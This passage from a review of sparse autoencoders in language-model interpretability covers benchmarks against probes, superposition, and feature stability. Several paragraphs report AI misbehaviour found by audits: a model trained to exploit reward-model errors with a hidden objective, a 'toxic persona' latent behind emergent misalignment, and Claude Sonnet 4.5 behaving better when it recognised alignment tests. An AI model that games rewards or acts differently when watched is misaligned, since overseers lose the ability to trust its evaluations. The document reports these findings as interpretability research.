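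In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied which output tokens each latent directly promotes, ignoring the text that activates it. They multiplied the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score output tokens. About a quarter of the Gemma Scope latents promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "frozen", "freezing" and "freezer", though the exact share depends on the cutoffs used. Ablation supported the distinction between these latents and the rest. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they removed 100 coherent latents per layer and compared each with another latent of matched size. Removing the coherent one had a larger effect on its top token in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The other latents may still do something useful, such as changing which tokens the next layer attends to, but a label drawn from activating text would not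 reveal it.

### SAEs against simpler methods

An SAE with accurate labels may still not be the best tool for a given job. A common alternative is to take the average activations on examples with a concept and subtract the average on examples without it. The difference is a direction that can be used to detect the concept and steer the model. Templeton and colleagues tried this with the same few examples they had used to find certain latents. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, and in most cases couldn't steer with them, even where clamping the latent had worked. They limited this claim to cases with very few examples.

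The result reversed with more examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering methods on two layers each of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published labels for Gemma Scope latents, and the supervised methods got 144 synthetic training examples per concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

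| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |

In the two SAE rows, choosing a latent with labelled examples instead of by its published label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE often had a suitable latent that selection by label had missed. But even the better choice only matched a classifier that counts words, and it didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automatic labels, which often described particular tokens and missed more abstract concepts.

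Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that better labels could help with steering too. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept only the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents then steered about as well as the LoRA baseline from AxBench, although prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal. It shows that well-chosen latents can steer well, but they selected concepts for which the SAE already had a good latent. A user who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find a good latent for it.

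The most thorough comparison for detection is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising logical entailment. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and theirs used either the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B or up to 128 SAE latents. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They chose SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance.

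Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better when data were poor, because a few meaningful latents should leave less room for overfitting. They tested SAE probes with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes, and with up to half of the training labels randomly flipped, but found no gain on average in any of these settings. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. SAEs helped expose spurious patterns and quality problems in the datasets, but simple methods applied to the raw activations could find these too.

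Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), where they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompt. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on these prompts than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction loses relevant information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

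Better SAEs might close some of these gaps, but it is hard to tell which SAEs are better. SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025, compared over 200 SAEs and found that gains in sparsity and reconstruction didn't reliably carry over to practical tasks. Chanin (2026) then audited the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* On two of them, which remove latents linked to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers, an SAE's score could fall as it trained for longer. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, each trained from three random starts, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction. The most reliable practical test was based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

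### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In every task where SAEs lost, researchers had specified the concept in advance. With labelled examples, they can train a probe to find whichever direction in the activation space best separates examples with the concept from those without it, whereas an SAE offers only the directions it learned for reconstruction. SAEs should have an advantage when researchers don't know what to look for, because they supply millions of candidate concepts without requiring a dataset for each.

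In an early example, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model responded that it had, which is impossible while the word is still in its input. They looked at the latents active just before the answer and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Clamping this latent at twice its maximum activation made the model output the word and respond that it couldn't forget it. The researchers wrote that they might not have thought to build a probe for internal conflict.

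In 2025, OpenAI used the same approach on a larger problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as incorrect advice in one field, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared the activity of SAE latents in GPT-4o before and after this training, then steered with the latents whose activity had risen most. The latent with the strongest effect had been most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and lowering it in the retrained model made them less common. A probe could also have detected this "toxic persona", but only after someone had thought to look for it.

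Anthropic has used SAEs in alignment audits, which are investigations of whether a model has hidden or harmful aims. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using SAEs, analysis of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had neither, so the exercise doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

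Later in 2025, Anthropic used SAEs to study Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model with no planted objective, before its release. Its researchers looked for latents that had become more active on alignment tests during training, and found several related to fake or suspicious situations. When they suppressed these latents, the model was less likely to say it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. This suggested that some of its good behaviour in the tests depended on recognising them as tests.

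## Do the results show that large models store features in superposition?

If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, an SAE with many more latents than dimensions should find many distinct, meaningful directions. All three projects found them, which supports the superposition hypothesis. But the millions of latents can make this evidence look stronger than it is, because researchers choose the number of latents before training, and a larger SAE can learn more directions whether or not the model has more features.

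Suppose a layer with 200 dimensions represents 100 colours and 100 shapes, each along its own direction and all at right angles, so that it has no superposition. An SAE with 10,000 latents could still learn a distinct, easily labelled latent for every coloured shape, such as "blue square". The L1 penalty even favours this, because separate latents for "blue" and "square", each at strength 1, add up to a penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same activation at a strength of 1.41. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller version of this example to explain why large SAEs may learn combinations instead of basic features. The case for superposition therefore depends on how many latents are separate features of the model.

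### What the larger SAEs added

To test whether their residual-stream SAE had only rediscovered single neurons from earlier layers, Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents from their 1-million-latent SAE with every neuron in those layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the SAE had learned something that inspecting neurons would miss. This doesn't establish superposition, because features at exact right angles to each other may also not align with individual neurons.

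The range of concepts the SAEs cover is more relevant. The SAEs with 4 million and 34 million latents had a group of latents about earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing related in the corresponding region of the smallest SAE. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest SAE, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

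Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of its own latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, which puts that frequency at roughly once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents. That SAE would also need far more training data, a trillion tokens if it took 1,000 examples to learn a concept.

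The rule held at all three SAE sizes, with no sign that the SAEs were running out of concepts to find. We would expect this if the layer represents many more concepts than the SAEs found. But the SAEs were trained on text very similar to the model's own training data, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency mattered because it affected what the model learned or what the SAE learned.

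A model can also represent information for which the SAE has no latent. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. The model may therefore have features for the missing boroughs that the SAE failed to find, or it may represent the boroughs as combinations of other features, without a separate direction for each.

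### Split and combined latents

Some of the growth in latents comes from feature splitting. One San Francisco latent in Anthropic's smallest SAE corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. To find out how much of the growth adds new information, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, mostly on GPT-2 small. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates something the SAE already represents.

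The larger SAEs contained both kinds of latent. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, gave a quick way to distinguish them. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to add information. When the SAE size increased from 768 latents to 1,536, 657 of the latents in the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Splitting therefore can't explain all of the growth in the number of latents.

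But even a latent with a precise label may be a combination of features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 latent directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small. It broke the "Albert Einstein" latent into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction, but it explained 55% of the variance among the directions. This suggests that much of the larger dictionary consists of combinations. 2,304 is still three times the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small, but the researchers chose this number too.

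*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related problem called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with L" direction to the lion latent. The general latent then fails to activate on "lion" for no apparent reason, and the lion latent contains two features. Absorption would be a problem even if the SAE had exactly as many latents as the model has features.

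### Features shaped like rings

Counts are also wrong if a feature isn't a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, arranges the months in a ring. Moving an activation around the ring changes the model's predictions about months. In an existing SAE, they selected 77 latents that responded to the names of the twelve months.

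A ring can produce any number of latents. Take a ring of radius 1 in a plane, and let the SAE use only one latent for each point. With $N$ evenly spaced directions, the worst point lies halfway between two of them, and its reconstruction error is $\sin(180°/N)$. That is 0.26 for 12 latents and 0.13 for 24, so halving the error takes twice as many latents. For a feature with $d$ dimensions and an SAE that uses at most $k$ latents for it, with $k < d$, Dalili and Mahdavi proved that the number of latents needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

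$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

They assume that the feature can vary freely in all $d$ dimensions, at least over some region. With two active latents, four directions (right, left, up and down) can represent every point on the ring. They proved that an L1 penalty still favours adding more directions, because a diagonal latent reaches a diagonal point at a lower total strength. This second proof doesn't cover TopK.

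The superposition hypothesis can be adapted to fit such features by giving each one a small subspace instead of a single direction, with the subspaces almost at right angles to each other. The test of superposition would then be whether the features' dimensions add up to more than the number of dimensions in the layer. The ring of months would count as two dimensions, however many latents an SAE used to represent it.

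### Latents that depend on the starting point

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a random seed. If SAEs uncovered a fixed list of features, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents matched between seeds. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, 42% matched between two SAEs, and about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of eight others. Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. Agreement fell as the SAEs grew, which is worrying for SAEs with millions of latents.

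Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents because those were active less often.

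The unstable latents also weren't random, since together they occupied a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones did, and this region was closely matched across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different SAEs can divide the same plane in different ways, just as they could cut a ring at different points. This is one way instability can arise, but it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

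The stable latents are better evidence for superposition than a raw count of latents. About 8,550 latents were stable in a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so most of them can't be at right angles to each other. Some could still be combinations of features, since a "blue square" latent might also reappear in every run.

The share of unstable latents also depends on the sparsity rule. At similar sparsity, SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had only 0.3% unstable latents but explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK). Anthropic used the ReLU design, so its latents may be more reproducible than OpenAI's, but nobody has reported the same test on SAEs as large as theirs.

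### Networks and latents left random

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a useful baseline for SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model then labelled and scored the latents. For the larger models, latents from the random copies scored about as well as latents from the trained models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

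Sparse autoencoders may find interpretable latents in an untrained network because it gives each of about 50,000 tokens its own random vector, and so has many more token directions than dimensions. Its layers can preserve this structure. If an activation is a sum $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$ with few active terms, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $a_1 W w_1 + a_2 W w_2 + \dots$, which has the same few active terms. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that random layers may also make activations sparser, but they didn't determine whether preserved structure or added sparsity explains their results. In either case, finding many interpretable latents doesn't show that the network learned during training to store abstract features in superposition.

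Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract features. In the random copies, latents at every depth were active on only one or a few tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents fell sharply when they trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, although the latents' labels could still score well.

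The SAEs with near-random directions that Shi and colleagues describe in their survey come from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary trained language model, and required each latent's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after unrestricted training. The restriction is looser than it seems, because a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting direction. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so learning the directions does help reconstruction.

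### The part that SAEs leave out

Anthropic's SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Researchers sometimes call the unexplained remainder "dark matter". It could consist of rare features that a larger SAE would find, which would fit the superposition hypothesis. It could also contain something that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

SAEs can leave much of the variance in activations unexplained even when features are in superposition, as a test on synthetic data shows. Korznikov and colleagues built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, so the features were in superposition by construction. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Each SAE had the right number of latents, but the four designs tested explained only about 71% of the variance. TopK, which OpenAI used, recovered 43% of the true features. The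 other three, including Gemma Scope's JumpReLU design, recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong latents, even when correct ones exist.

The error floor in OpenAI's scaling law is harder to attribute to missing features, since adding latents doesn't lower it. Allowing more active latents barely lowers it. By the same formula, halving the floor would take about 3,500 times as many active latents.

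### How many features could fit?

We can at least calculate whether a layer has room for so many features. In a space with $n$ dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. If 100 features are active at strength 1 and their interference with another feature all has the same sign, it adds up to 1, as much as if that feature were itself active. To rule out this worst case, the layer's width must grow roughly with the square of the number of features active at once. The total number of features stored matters much less, because the required width grows only with its logarithm.

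Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved in 2026 that a layer needs nearly quadratic width for a single linear map to read every combination of active features correctly. Shi and colleagues contrast this with methods that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation, which can succeed with a width proportional to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. A real model may not need such a strict guarantee, because interference with random signs mostly cancels, leaving about 0.1 in the example above, and the model only has to handle combinations that occur in text. A layer could therefore hold a very large number of features, but this doesn't show that a trained model does so. Shi and colleagues also report that, for certain families of logical tasks, computing with features can take more width than storing them.

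All these estimates concern a single layer. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are in "cross-layer superposition", meaning that each is spread over several layers, because training does little to confine it to one. They chose the residual stream partly for this reason. If two earlier layers each write part of a feature, the parts add up there and a single latent can represent the whole. But if a later layer supplies another part, an SAE in the middle of the model captures only some of the feature. The researchers had no solution and considered the problem fundamental.

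They were fairly convinced that features and superposition are "a pragmatically useful theory", but wrote that it "still isn't that tested" and thought that variants with multi-dimensional features were quite plausible. Later tests have strengthened the evidence for overlapping directions in small open models, but have also given more reason to doubt that each latent is one feature.
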